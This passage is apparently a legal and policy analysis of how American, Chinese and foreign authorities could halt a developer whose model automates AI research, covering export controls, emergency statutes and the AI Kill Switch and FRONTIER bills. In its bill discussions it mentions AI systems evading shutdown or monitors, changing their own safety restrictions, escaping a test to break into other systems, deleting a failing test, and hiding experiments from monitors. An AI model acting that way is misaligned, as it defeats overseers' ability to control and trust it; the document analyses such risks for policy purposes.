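The closest scientific precedent is the case of He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen who announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. The science ministry intervened only after the births, ordering everyone involved to suspend their research within days of his announcement. Guidelines from 2003 prohibited the work but carried no real penalties, so prosecutors charged He with practising medicine illegally. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China created a specific criminal offence in 2021.

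Regulators have moved just as fast against companies. On November 2, 2020, they interviewed Jack Ma and other leaders of Ant Group, a payments company. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which would have raised about $34 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had personally made the decision, but the government has not confirmed this. In July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the Cyberspace Administration opened a security review and barred it from registering new users. The review lasted a year and ended in a fine of about $1.2 billion. Existing customers could still order rides throughout, so the ban limited Didi's growth but did not shut it down.

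The 2021 campaign against bitcoin mining resembles order B more closely, because it targeted buildings full of specialised chips. On June 18, officials in Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mining sites within two days. Researchers at Cambridge University, who estimate miners' locations from their computers' internet addresses, recorded China's share of world mining falling to zero in July and August, then returning to about 22% in September. Some miners had probably kept running over the summer and hidden their locations. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips would be much harder to hide, but a developer could spread smaller jobs across rented machines.

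Recent instructions to AI companies are less well documented. The Cyberspace Administration announced in July 2025 that it had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in its H20 chip, and in January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders. Other accounts rest on unnamed sources. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that regulators had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying an Nvidia chip, and the Wall Street Journal reported earlier that year that officials had advised leading AI researchers and executives not to visit the United States. The Financial Times also reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips, but the training runs kept failing and the company returned to Nvidia's. If that is right, officials can redirect a laboratory's work but cannot ensure that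 the new approach succeeds.

Chinese officials have also restricted an AI system over its behaviour. In early 2026, as Zhang and colleagues describe, they limited the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The officials cited data security, and the national cyber emergency centre warned that the agent might delete important information by mistake. The restriction applied to state organisations and did not stop anyone from developing agents.

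### Whether China could stop research faster

People often claim that China could halt AI research faster than a democracy, partly because of how its courts work. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* describes them as not meaningfully independent of the Party. A company can sue a government agency, but it normally has to obey the agency's order in the meantime. Courts cannot hear challenges to acts of state, such as national defence measures, or administrative suits against Party committees. A developer in China would therefore have almost no chance of getting a restraining order, which an American developer would seek on the first day.

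The American and Chinese systems differ least on the first day of a halt. Anthropic took its models offline within hours of the American export-control letter in June 2026, before any court was involved. China's advantage would appear in the following weeks, when an American judge might lift a halt and a Chinese judge almost certainly would not. An order that was mistaken or had a weak legal basis could therefore last much longer in China.

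How quickly the state can act also depends on when officials learn of the research. Officials did not notice, or at least did not stop, He Jiankui's experiment until he announced it. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about a new illness. The emergency law now provides for punishing officials who delay or conceal reports, but officials in a city that has invested in an AI company still have reasons to describe the company's progress as safe. Secrecy makes this worse because few outside evaluators or journalists could contradict the official account.

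The Chinese state would find it much easier to stop one known developer than to enforce a national halt. For a national halt, it would need to know which computers to stop, and China's computing capacity is spread over many data centres with different owners, from local governments to telecoms companies. A Beijing think tank quoted by Domino Theory complained of a similar problem in military planning, arguing that civilian assets the state cannot quickly identify and organise are "just potential resources and not actual defense capabilities".

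The largest doubt is whether China's leaders would want to stop AI research. They see AI as important to economic growth and military power, and a halt would help American rivals unless they paused too. The Jamestown Foundation's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* describes a system designed to turn civilian technology, including AI, to military use. Ant, Didi and the bitcoin miners were easier targets because stopping them did not threaten a national priority. After the warning, leaders might prefer to take over the research. China could probably enforce a halt for longer than a democracy, but the evidence does not show that it would order one sooner.

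### Orders against a Chinese developer

Officials could carry out order A, the demand for information, in several ways. The emergency law lets governments require information they need for handling an emergency, though the developer could argue that none had begun. Even in peacetime, the mobilisation law obliges organisations to answer surveys of resources useful for defence. Such a survey would reveal how many chips the developer had, but probably not how fast its research was going. Interviewing executives would be simpler, but those who expected a halt would have reason to understate what the model could do, and officials would need their own experts to notice.

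Order B would most likely begin with an interview too. The Data Security Law provides the best formal basis for the order, because regulators could treat the training run and the model's internal use as risky data processing and tell the company to stop both. If managers stalled, the electricity company could cut the supply, as happened to the miners in Sichuan. An abrupt cut might damage equipment, so officials would probably let the engineers shut the site down first.

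The emergency law clearly supports Order D. It lets governments requisition equipment and facilities they urgently need to respond to an emergency, but they must return the property and pay "fair and reasonable" compensation. The government could also take the chips for military research under the mobilisation law, which would speed up the work that the warning was about. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), as published by China Daily, limits compensation for defence requisitions to direct economic losses. As in France, the developer might therefore recover its costs but not its expected profits.

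China has broader secrecy laws than the United States for carrying out order E, which would keep the research methods unpublished. The State Secrets Law covers scientific and technological matters whose disclosure could harm national security, and a developer that worked on government projects would already have secrecy duties. It is less clear how officials would classify a method that a private company had invented alone. In April 2020, two Chinese universities posted and then removed notices describing a central rule that academic papers on the origin of Covid-19 needed official approval before submission. CNN reported the rule, but the government did not publicly confirm it. Officials could easily give a similar instruction to one AI company, so they might not need to classify its method. Keeping methods unpublished would be a bigger change for a Chinese developer than for an American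 one, because several leading Chinese laboratories publish their methods and release their weights. Rivals would notice if one of them suddenly stopped.

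## Orders that reach compute in other countries

Order F would extend the other orders to the developer's foreign site, which holds a third of its chips. Britain or France could use its emergency laws to shut down a site on its own soil. The US government can forbid much of what Americans do abroad, but it cannot send officials to switch off a data centre in another country without that country's consent.

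### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers distinguish jurisdiction to prescribe, the right to make a rule, from jurisdiction to enforce, the right to compel obedience by arresting people or seizing property. The Permanent Court of International Justice relied on this distinction in the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer had sunk a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkey had prosecuted the French officer on watch. The court let the prosecution stand because states have wide freedom to make rules about conduct or property outside their borders. But it held that no state may use its power on another's territory without permission.

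Governments usually justify such rules by territory or nationality. A state governs what is inside its borders, and it may regulate its own citizens and companies anywhere. The United States also claims control based on an item's origin. On this view, American export law still applies to American technology, and to some foreign goods made with it, after they change owners.

European governments rejected that claim in 1982, when President Reagan barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign firms licensed to use American technology, from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told companies to deliver anyway. A Dutch court ordered one subsidiary to fulfil its contract, reasoning that a company incorporated in the Netherlands was Dutch even if Americans owned it. Reagan lifted the ban that November.

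### A site the developer owns

If the developer owns the foreign site, officials could give the order to the parent company. Its engineers in the United States could stop the work remotely, and the company would have strong reasons to obey because its headquarters and 100,000 of its chips are there.

A statute would still have to authorize the order. American courts presume that a law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and the Defense Production Act's allocation clause does not mention facilities abroad. Officials could argue that the order regulates what the parent company's engineers do in California. That argument is reasonable if those engineers run the foreign site, but weaker if the site has its own managers.

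The International Emergency Economic Powers Act may be more useful for reaching compute abroad than compute in the United States. If a British or French subsidiary owns the chips, it would probably count as a foreign national with an interest in them, which satisfies one of the Act's two conditions. The president would still have to meet the other by identifying a threat that came largely from abroad. The president could then forbid the American parent company and its American staff to deal with those chips.

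### A site rented from an American cloud company

If the developer rents the site, the US government could give the order to the cloud company instead. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments require cloud companies to keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. The paper argues that these companies could probably recognise a large training run and measure its computing power from the billing records and basic hardware usage data they already have. They could not check finer details, such as the training data, without seeing the customer's code and data. A cloud company could therefore confirm that the developer had stopped training, but it probably could not determine how much of the developer's research the model had been doing.

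Congress is considering a much milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. Introduced in June 2026, it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

Cloud companies can quickly cut off a customer abroad. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the EU sanctioned Nayara. The refiner sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

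### Export rules that follow the chips

American export law covers exports, re-exports (from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes of user or use within a foreign country). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites the statute that lets Commerce regulate all three for items "subject to U.S. jurisdiction".

Foreign-direct-product rules extend that category to foreign-made items produced directly from specified American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on it. Most of Nvidia's AI chips are made in Taiwan using American technology, so the rules can apply to those chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide.

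On November 19, 2026, Commerce began using these powers to control who may rent chips abroad. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold.

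The rule controls the supply of chips and treats remote use as a reason to require a licence, so it mostly avoids the old dispute over whether remote access is itself an export. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the rule narrows but does not entirely reverse Commerce's long-standing position that such access is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would go further and control remote access itself.

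The rule would not affect the developer in the test case, which is American and does its own research. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's licence requirement also applies when a data centre switches to a restricted use after the chips have arrived, even if their current holder had no part in the original sale. Commerce could write a similar rule requiring a licence before a foreign data centre uses American chips to automate AI research. Commerce would then have clearer authority over the 50,000 chips abroad than over the 100,000 at home, because a change of use inside the United States is not an export, re-export or in-country transfer.

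Commerce could act quickly, since the November rule took effect three days after officials filed it and the public could comment only afterwards. But the site in the test case is already doing the research, so its use might not change after the new rule took effect. The November rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threatens their supply of new chips but does not directly stop them from using the chips they already have.

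The same rule removed the control category that the Biden administration had created for model weights. *After Claude Fable 5 Ban*, a report on it-daily.net, says the June order against Anthropic was based on this category, but that is hard to reconcile with the provisions cited in the letter. Commerce can no longer start enforcing the category to stop the developer from sending weights to its foreign site. It would have to create a new category or use another legal basis, such as the military-intelligence rule.

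### Licence conditions for state-backed firms

A foreign state-backed firm might instead own the site and run American chips under licence. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two such firms, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. It made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements. Advanced chips for either country still need a licence, because the November 2026 rule restored the requirement for a group of countries that includes both.

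Officials have the most influence before the chips arrive, when they could require a firm to accept inspections, limits on its customers and a duty to stop computing if Commerce orders it to. Commerce can later suspend or revoke a licence without notice, but that does not recover chips already delivered. It can also put the firm on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling to it. A rule that would automatically extend such listings to companies the firm owns is suspended until January 10, 2027, so for now Commerce would have to list the subsidiary running the site by name.

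If the American developer was renting the chips, an order to the developer would be simpler. It would stop the developer's work there, but the owner could let someone else use the chips.

Commerce now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on future chips. Singapore was reviewing the rule the day after it was announced (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers*).

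### A site with no American link

If a foreign company did the same research with its own staff and Chinese chips, the United States could not claim jurisdiction based on territory or nationality. It might still claim jurisdiction based on the chips' origin. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made with American technology and that using them could violate export rules. But a company with no American suppliers, customers or bank could ignore the warning. The U.S. government would then have to persuade the host government to act, or threaten sanctions against the company's business partners.

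### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether they have been diverted to a forbidden country. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company declarations and signals from the chips themselves among the options. A chip's response time limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within ten milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it.

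The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet them. In mid-November, Congress was considering adding the bill to its annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the House committee's version gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, so owners could move chips before inspectors arrived.

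Location checks would help with order F if the developer tried to move chips to an undisclosed site. They would not reveal what the chips were computing, and the bill is meant to detect smuggling rather than switch chips off.

### Records held abroad

Officials would also want the foreign site's records for order A. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even when they store it abroad. Congress passed it while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Agreements under the Act with Britain, in force since 2022, and Australia, in force since 2024, let investigators on each side seek data directly from the other side's companies.

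The Act would help little in the test case. It relies on warrants, subpoenas and court orders, mostly in criminal investigations, and the developer has broken no law. It also covers companies that offer services to the public, so it could apply to a cloud company renting out the site but probably not to the developer's internal files. A Defense Production Act subpoena to the parent would work better, since American courts often make companies hand over foreign records they control.

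### What Washington can cut off

Logins are the quickest thing to cut off. If engineers in California run the foreign site, the company could stop the jobs and revoke access within minutes. But local technicians can reach the machines, and someone with administrator rights might restart the jobs.

The developer can easily stop sending new weights, but it cannot recall a copy from someone who refuses to delete it. It could prepare by encrypting the weights and keeping the key on an American server. Withdrawing the key would stop machines abroad from loading the model again, although a model already running would have readable weights in memory.

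Cutting off software updates and spare parts would take much longer to work. Chips can keep running on old software. Meta reported roughly 200 chip and memory failures during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s in 2024. At that rate, 50,000 chips would have about 700 failures in sixty days, or 1.4%, even if each failure disabled a different chip for good. Russian airlines kept flying Western jets for years after the United States banned parts and servicing in 2022, partly by taking parts from other planes. The Chinese telecoms company ZTE did stop its main operations within a month of an American ban in 2018, but it needed a constant supply of components to make new products.

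The US government cannot remotely cut off the local electricity supply to a data center in another country or send its technicians home. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. If the host government wants the machines to keep running, they might run for years without American support.

### What the host state can do

A host government can seize the site or put someone else in charge of it. In 1965 the US Treasury told Fruehauf, a Detroit manufacturer, to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, which appointed a temporary administrator to carry out the contract. The Treasury then dropped its demand because the parent no longer controlled the subsidiary. A French court could likewise appoint an administrator for the developer's site, but the administrator would also need usable model weights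 and people who understood the system.

Blocking statutes forbid companies to obey certain foreign laws. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which ministers used in the pipeline dispute, applies to foreign measures that control international trade and threaten British trading interests. It would fit an American export rule better than a parent company's decision to stop its own research. The EU's 1996 blocking statute applies only to listed laws, mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, although the Commission can add others. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that judges must consider whether enforcing the statute would cause a company disproportionate losses.

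These laws can leave a company facing penalties whichever government it obeys. American judges can take foreign law into account, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that a French blocking statute did not prevent them from ordering a company to produce documents. The developer would probably obey the US government, since most of its business is in the United States, but its French managers might not, because they could be prosecuted in France.

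Investment treaties let foreign investors seek compensation from a host state, often through arbitration. They would not help the developer challenge an order from its own government. The United States has no bilateral investment treaty with Britain, France or the United Arab Emirates, so if one of them seized the site, the developer might have to rely on local courts unless it had invested through a third country that had a treaty with the host. Even with a treaty, it could lose if the host had acted for public safety. In 2016 arbitrators rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over cigarette-packaging rules meant to protect health.

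### How Europe read the June shutdown

European governments' willingness to help may depend partly on how they remember June 2026, when the American order against Anthropic cut off their citizens' access to its most advanced models. The French MP Philippe Latombe called it a "kill switch". Gabriel Attal, a presidential candidate, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The European Commission said the controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The Next Web (2026) noted that Brussels had to negotiate for access with the White House rather than with Anthropic.

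In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis argues that the order was not aimed at allies. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. When that failed, they used export controls, which were the quickest legal tool available and work by restricting foreigners. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had more to do with Anthropic itself than with foreign use of AI. Either explanation makes a deliberate attack on Europe unlikely.

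The intention matters less to a government that depends on American AI. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a Washington policy institute, concluded that the United States had shown it could withdraw access worldwide and leave allies without any real recourse. Christakis accepts that the dependence is real and criticises Washington for not consulting or even notifying its allies. But he thinks European authorities would also have felt pressure to act if they had received a credible warning about such a model.

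That suggests the US government should share its evidence with the host government as soon as it orders the developer to stop. American officials have no right to guard the machines there, but the host could then do so under its own law. The host might still refuse, especially if it wanted the chips for its own projects. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight unless governments adopt similar rules. The developer could revoke its engineers' access within hours while the two governments discussed the evidence, but only the host could stop local staff from switching the machines back on.

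## Whether existing law is enough or a standby statute is needed

In the test case, American law clearly supports only order A, the demand for information. In the table, "clear" means a court would very probably uphold the order, "arguable" means officials would have a serious case but could lose, and "absent" means the law gives them no real basis. The last column covers the laws on communications, secrecy and military procurement.

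| Order | Defense Production Act | Export controls | Emergency economic powers | Other laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: report | Clear | Absent | Arguable, for foreign-linked property | Absent |
| B: stop training and internal use | Arguable, for a few days | Absent | Arguable, if foreigners own or financed the chips | Absent |
| C: keep the weights in place | Absent | Arguable, for foreign transfers only | Arguable, for foreign transfers only | Absent |
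| D: lend the compute | Arguable, and fairly strong | Absent | Absent | Arguable, for military orders |
| E: withhold the methods | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| F: act at the foreign site | Arguable, through the parent company | Arguable | Arguable | Absent |

Officials could improve a few of these entries without Congress. For example, publishing an export-control category for models that automate AI research would make order C clear for transfers abroad, though it would not help with order B.

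### The argument for a new law

Supporters of a standby statute argue that a government would need order B, the halt, more than any other order, and that no existing power clearly allows it. They add that when officials improvise a halt from other laws, the order is slow to justify and easy to abuse. If all of this is right, Congress should create the power before a warning arrives.

Order B matters most after a severe warning, but not after every warning. Officials need order A to find out whether the warning is correct, and order C prevents the one loss that no later order can repair. If AI has only doubled or tripled the pace of research, those two orders might be enough for the first few weeks. But neither slows the research down, which would matter far more if research were moving at ten times its old pace. This is a reason to include order B in the law but make it harder to obtain than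 order A.

People who think the older statutes are broad enough can cite Commerce's legally doubtful order against Anthropic in June 2026, which took effect within hours and which no court ever ruled on. Congress wrote those statutes broadly because it could not foresee every crisis, and judges are reluctant to overrule officials at the start of one. A precise new law might weaken the government, because a president who exceeded its limits would be acting against the will of Congress, which is when Justice Jackson considered presidential power weakest.

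However, a similar letter would not stop a developer whose only users are its own staff. Representative Ted Lieu's office also complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law". The other main candidate, the allocation power, expires on December 11 unless Congress renews it. The old statutes could probably produce a halt of a few days, or longer if the developer cooperated, but they are a poor basis for stopping an unwilling developer for months.

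Improvised orders can be issued very quickly, as the June letter was, but an allocation order would take longer because it requires a plan. The evidence that officials have abused existing powers is stronger than the evidence that improvised orders are slow. Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. But officials could abuse a new power too, so this evidence supports a new statute only if that statute would be harder to misuse than the laws they use now.

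### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. Lieu's office posted a draft dated July 13, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Its coverage thresholds, reporting deadline and penalties match those of the introduced bill, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

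The bill would require large AI companies to keep a working means of shutting their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. It would cover a system only if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. At $2.95 an hour for an H100, the developer's 100,000 American chips would pass the $100 million threshold in about two weeks.

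The department could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. Four kinds of incident would count. The first is interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down. The second is a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The third is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The fourth is loss of control, meaning that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples of loss of control include a system changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

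Most of these incidents require no harm, and the definition of loss of control could cover fairly ordinary malfunctions. For example, an agent that deleted a failing software test when its operator wanted it to fix the program would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal. But something must already have gone wrong. One supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the text, however, a credible risk affects only which shutdown tools companies must maintain.

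Any order must be proportionate to the incident. It may require the company to stop inference (running the trained model), cut off some or all users, or shut the system down. The company must then preserve the weights and activity records, and the department must check that the company has complied, inspecting the site if necessary.

A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider the order, which remains in force in the meantime. The department must answer within five days, or the request fails automatically. The company might therefore wait a week for a decision from the same officials who gave the order. It also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling, no maximum length for the order and no right to compensation.

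Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of $20 million a day, or $1.2 billion over sixty days. Other violations could bring a fine of $2 million a day. The department would have to hold a hearing before imposing either fine, so the attorney general's power to seek a court order would probably matter more in the first week.

### Applying it to the test case

On the day of the warning, the department could not use the bill to issue order B. The model is doing the research its developer asked for, so there has been no covered incident, however fast the research is going. Like the British amendment NC12, the bill is designed for a released system that has already caused trouble.

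It might not cover the developer, since the company has not offered the new model to anyone. The company would be covered if an older model on sale had earned $500 million. Officials could then argue that an order may also apply to the unreleased model, since they may stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity" and the new model cost enough to qualify as one. The company would answer that Congress meant to regulate systems that other people use.

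The department could also try to widen the coverage itself. The bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of becoming law and every year afterwards, considering, among other factors, the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI's national-security capabilities. The department might use this power to drop the condition that a company offer its system to others. A court could easily object that updating a definition does not include deleting one of its main conditions. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that a power to "modify" telephone regulation allowed only moderate changes.

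Suppose the company was covered and its research model then hid some experiments from the company's monitors. This would be an incident because it happened during real research rather than a structured test. The department could stop inference, which would end the model's internal use. Training is not on the list of actions, although officials could point out that the list is open-ended. An order to stop running the successor would also interrupt reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, but not pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learns to predict text.

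In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted to pass it before this Congress ends in early January. If it does not pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then have a House majority, and Lieu will join the House leadership.

### The FRONTIER Act

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), is much closer to order B. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July after reworking and narrowing their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call (2026) reported that the draft ran to 269 pages and would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says it also covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards.

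Under section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model. This covers both halves of order B, even if nobody outside the company has used the model. The power applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue.

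The secretary must find that there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must be involved in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

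Automating AI research is not on that list, so Commerce would have to show that the research model, or the successor it was helping to build, might escape control or do one of the other listed things. This would be easier than the word "imminent" suggests, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Officials could argue that the risk is already present even if the disaster is months away. The developer would reply that Congress would not have called this an emergency power if any foreseeable danger were enough to trigger it.

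Commerce could begin with a provisional order of up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgment. It would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, where Commerce would have to show adequate evidence. Commerce would then have thirty days to decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days, and Commerce could renew it by making a new finding each time.

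Under the bill, no court could review a provisional order until Commerce issued a final one, except for claims that the section itself, or the secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. This exception probably would not cover a developer claiming that a particular order punished it for criticising the government, which was Anthropic's main complaint against the Pentagon. A judge might read the exception broadly to allow such a claim. Otherwise, Commerce could stop a company for 45 days and let the order lapse without a judge ever considering the reasons for it.

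The bill handles the technical side of a halt better than the Kill Switch Act. An order would cover modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid it by renaming or copying the system. Commerce could forbid some uses and allow others, such as safety tests. An order would also bind the company's affiliates, which would help with order F if a subsidiary ran the foreign site. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and an executive who wilfully disobeyed could face up to ten years in prison.

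For order A, large developers would send Commerce a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Order C is less certain, because copying weights to another site may not count as development, deployment or internal use. The section does not provide for order D or order E.

Its most unusual clause would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a developer's work because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent officials from improvising another order like the one in June on the same grounds, though they could still cite different ones, such as foreign spying. If Commerce could not fit research automation into the definition of catastrophic risk, officials might turn to the older laws. The developer would then argue that Congress had already considered halts to internal research and decided how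 far to allow them.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill also went to the Science Committee. The main political dispute is over state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas. In a November 19 summary, Trahan's office proposed letting states keep stricter rules, but the sponsors had not published new text by the end of November.

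### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would operate without any emergency. It includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

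The length of the wait matters a great deal if research becomes very fast. If each new model could design and train its successor almost instantly, a 90-day wait would still limit the company to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. A 14-day wait would allow 26, which would barely constrain the company. The older model could keep doing research during the wait, so progress would slow rather than stop.

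Unlike an emergency order, a waiting period would not require officials to use evidence held by the company to prove that a particular model was dangerous, because the rule would apply to every model of the specified kind. It would also give officials time to test a model before the developer used it for AI research. But it would come too late in the test case, where the developer's model is already doing most of the research. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block risky training, which is closer to order B, though he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. In early December the plan was still an outline rather than a bill.

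### Designing a standby statute

Whether a statute would help in the test case depends largely on what triggers its powers. Powers available only after an incident would come too late, and officials may lack the evidence to meet a requirement to prove that a catastrophe is coming. Congress could instead let the warning itself justify a short halt, giving officials time to collect that evidence, and require a specific finding of danger for a longer one.

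The trigger also needs to keep up with the technology. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods allowed a developer to automate its research with a model below 10²⁶ operations, the emergency power would not apply.

Congress would also have to choose who decides. Homeland Security knows more about cyberattacks. Commerce already regulates AI chips, but it also promotes American industry. The Kill Switch Act requires the homeland security secretary to consult Commerce and the director of national intelligence. The FRONTIER Act requires the commerce secretary to consult a new under secretary for AI security, who cannot block the decision. Requiring a second department to agree would delay an order by hours or perhaps a day, which seems acceptable for an order that lasts beyond the first few days.

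The statute should let the government stop training, stop internal use and forbid copying the weights, because a ban on any one of these is useless if the company can get around it by doing another. Demanding information should require much less justification than ordering a halt. Order D could stay under the Defense Production Act, which already supports it fairly well. Order E would invite a First Amendment challenge that might delay the rest of the statute, so the statute should probably leave it out.

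An order's duration and its judicial review depend on each other. A 45-day order that no judge can examine is hard to defend when courts can consider a temporary restraining order within hours. But if a judge could easily suspend the halt on the first day, the statute might achieve nothing. A first order of about two weeks, which a judge could lift only if the government had no reasonable basis for it, would reduce both problems. The statute could then require the government to prove its case for any longer order. The Kill Switch Act lets a company go to court immediately, but its weakness is that the order never expires.

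Neither bill includes compensation. Under the gold-mine ruling, the government would probably owe nothing for a sixty-day halt, however much the developer lost. Paying every company would reward those that took the greatest risks. Paying only when a review found no reasonable basis for the halt would cost less and give officials a reason to check their evidence.

The last choice is whether the statute itself should expire. Neither bill sets an expiry date for its emergency power. A date five years ahead would force Congress to reconsider definitions that will probably be outdated by then. But it would also risk a lapse like those of the Defense Production Act, which H.R. 7688 would only postpone. A standby statute could avoid this by continuing for six months after its expiry date unless Congress voted to end it sooner.

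### Objections to a new power

Critics of the Kill Switch Act fear political misuse. Charles (2026) warned in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". That is an exaggeration, since officials would need an incident, but the Act defines loss of control so broadly that they could probably find one. An administration that disliked a company's politics could use a minor malfunction to demand a shutdown.

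Supporters of a standby statute reply that governments can already misuse older laws, and that requiring written findings, short-lived orders and prompt review would make misuse harder. This is a good reply to people who would rely on the older laws, but only if the new statute replaces them. Without something like the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause, officials could choose whichever law had the weakest safeguards.

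A different worry is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's September call for a slowdown by asking whether the industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of capture when it supported regulation.

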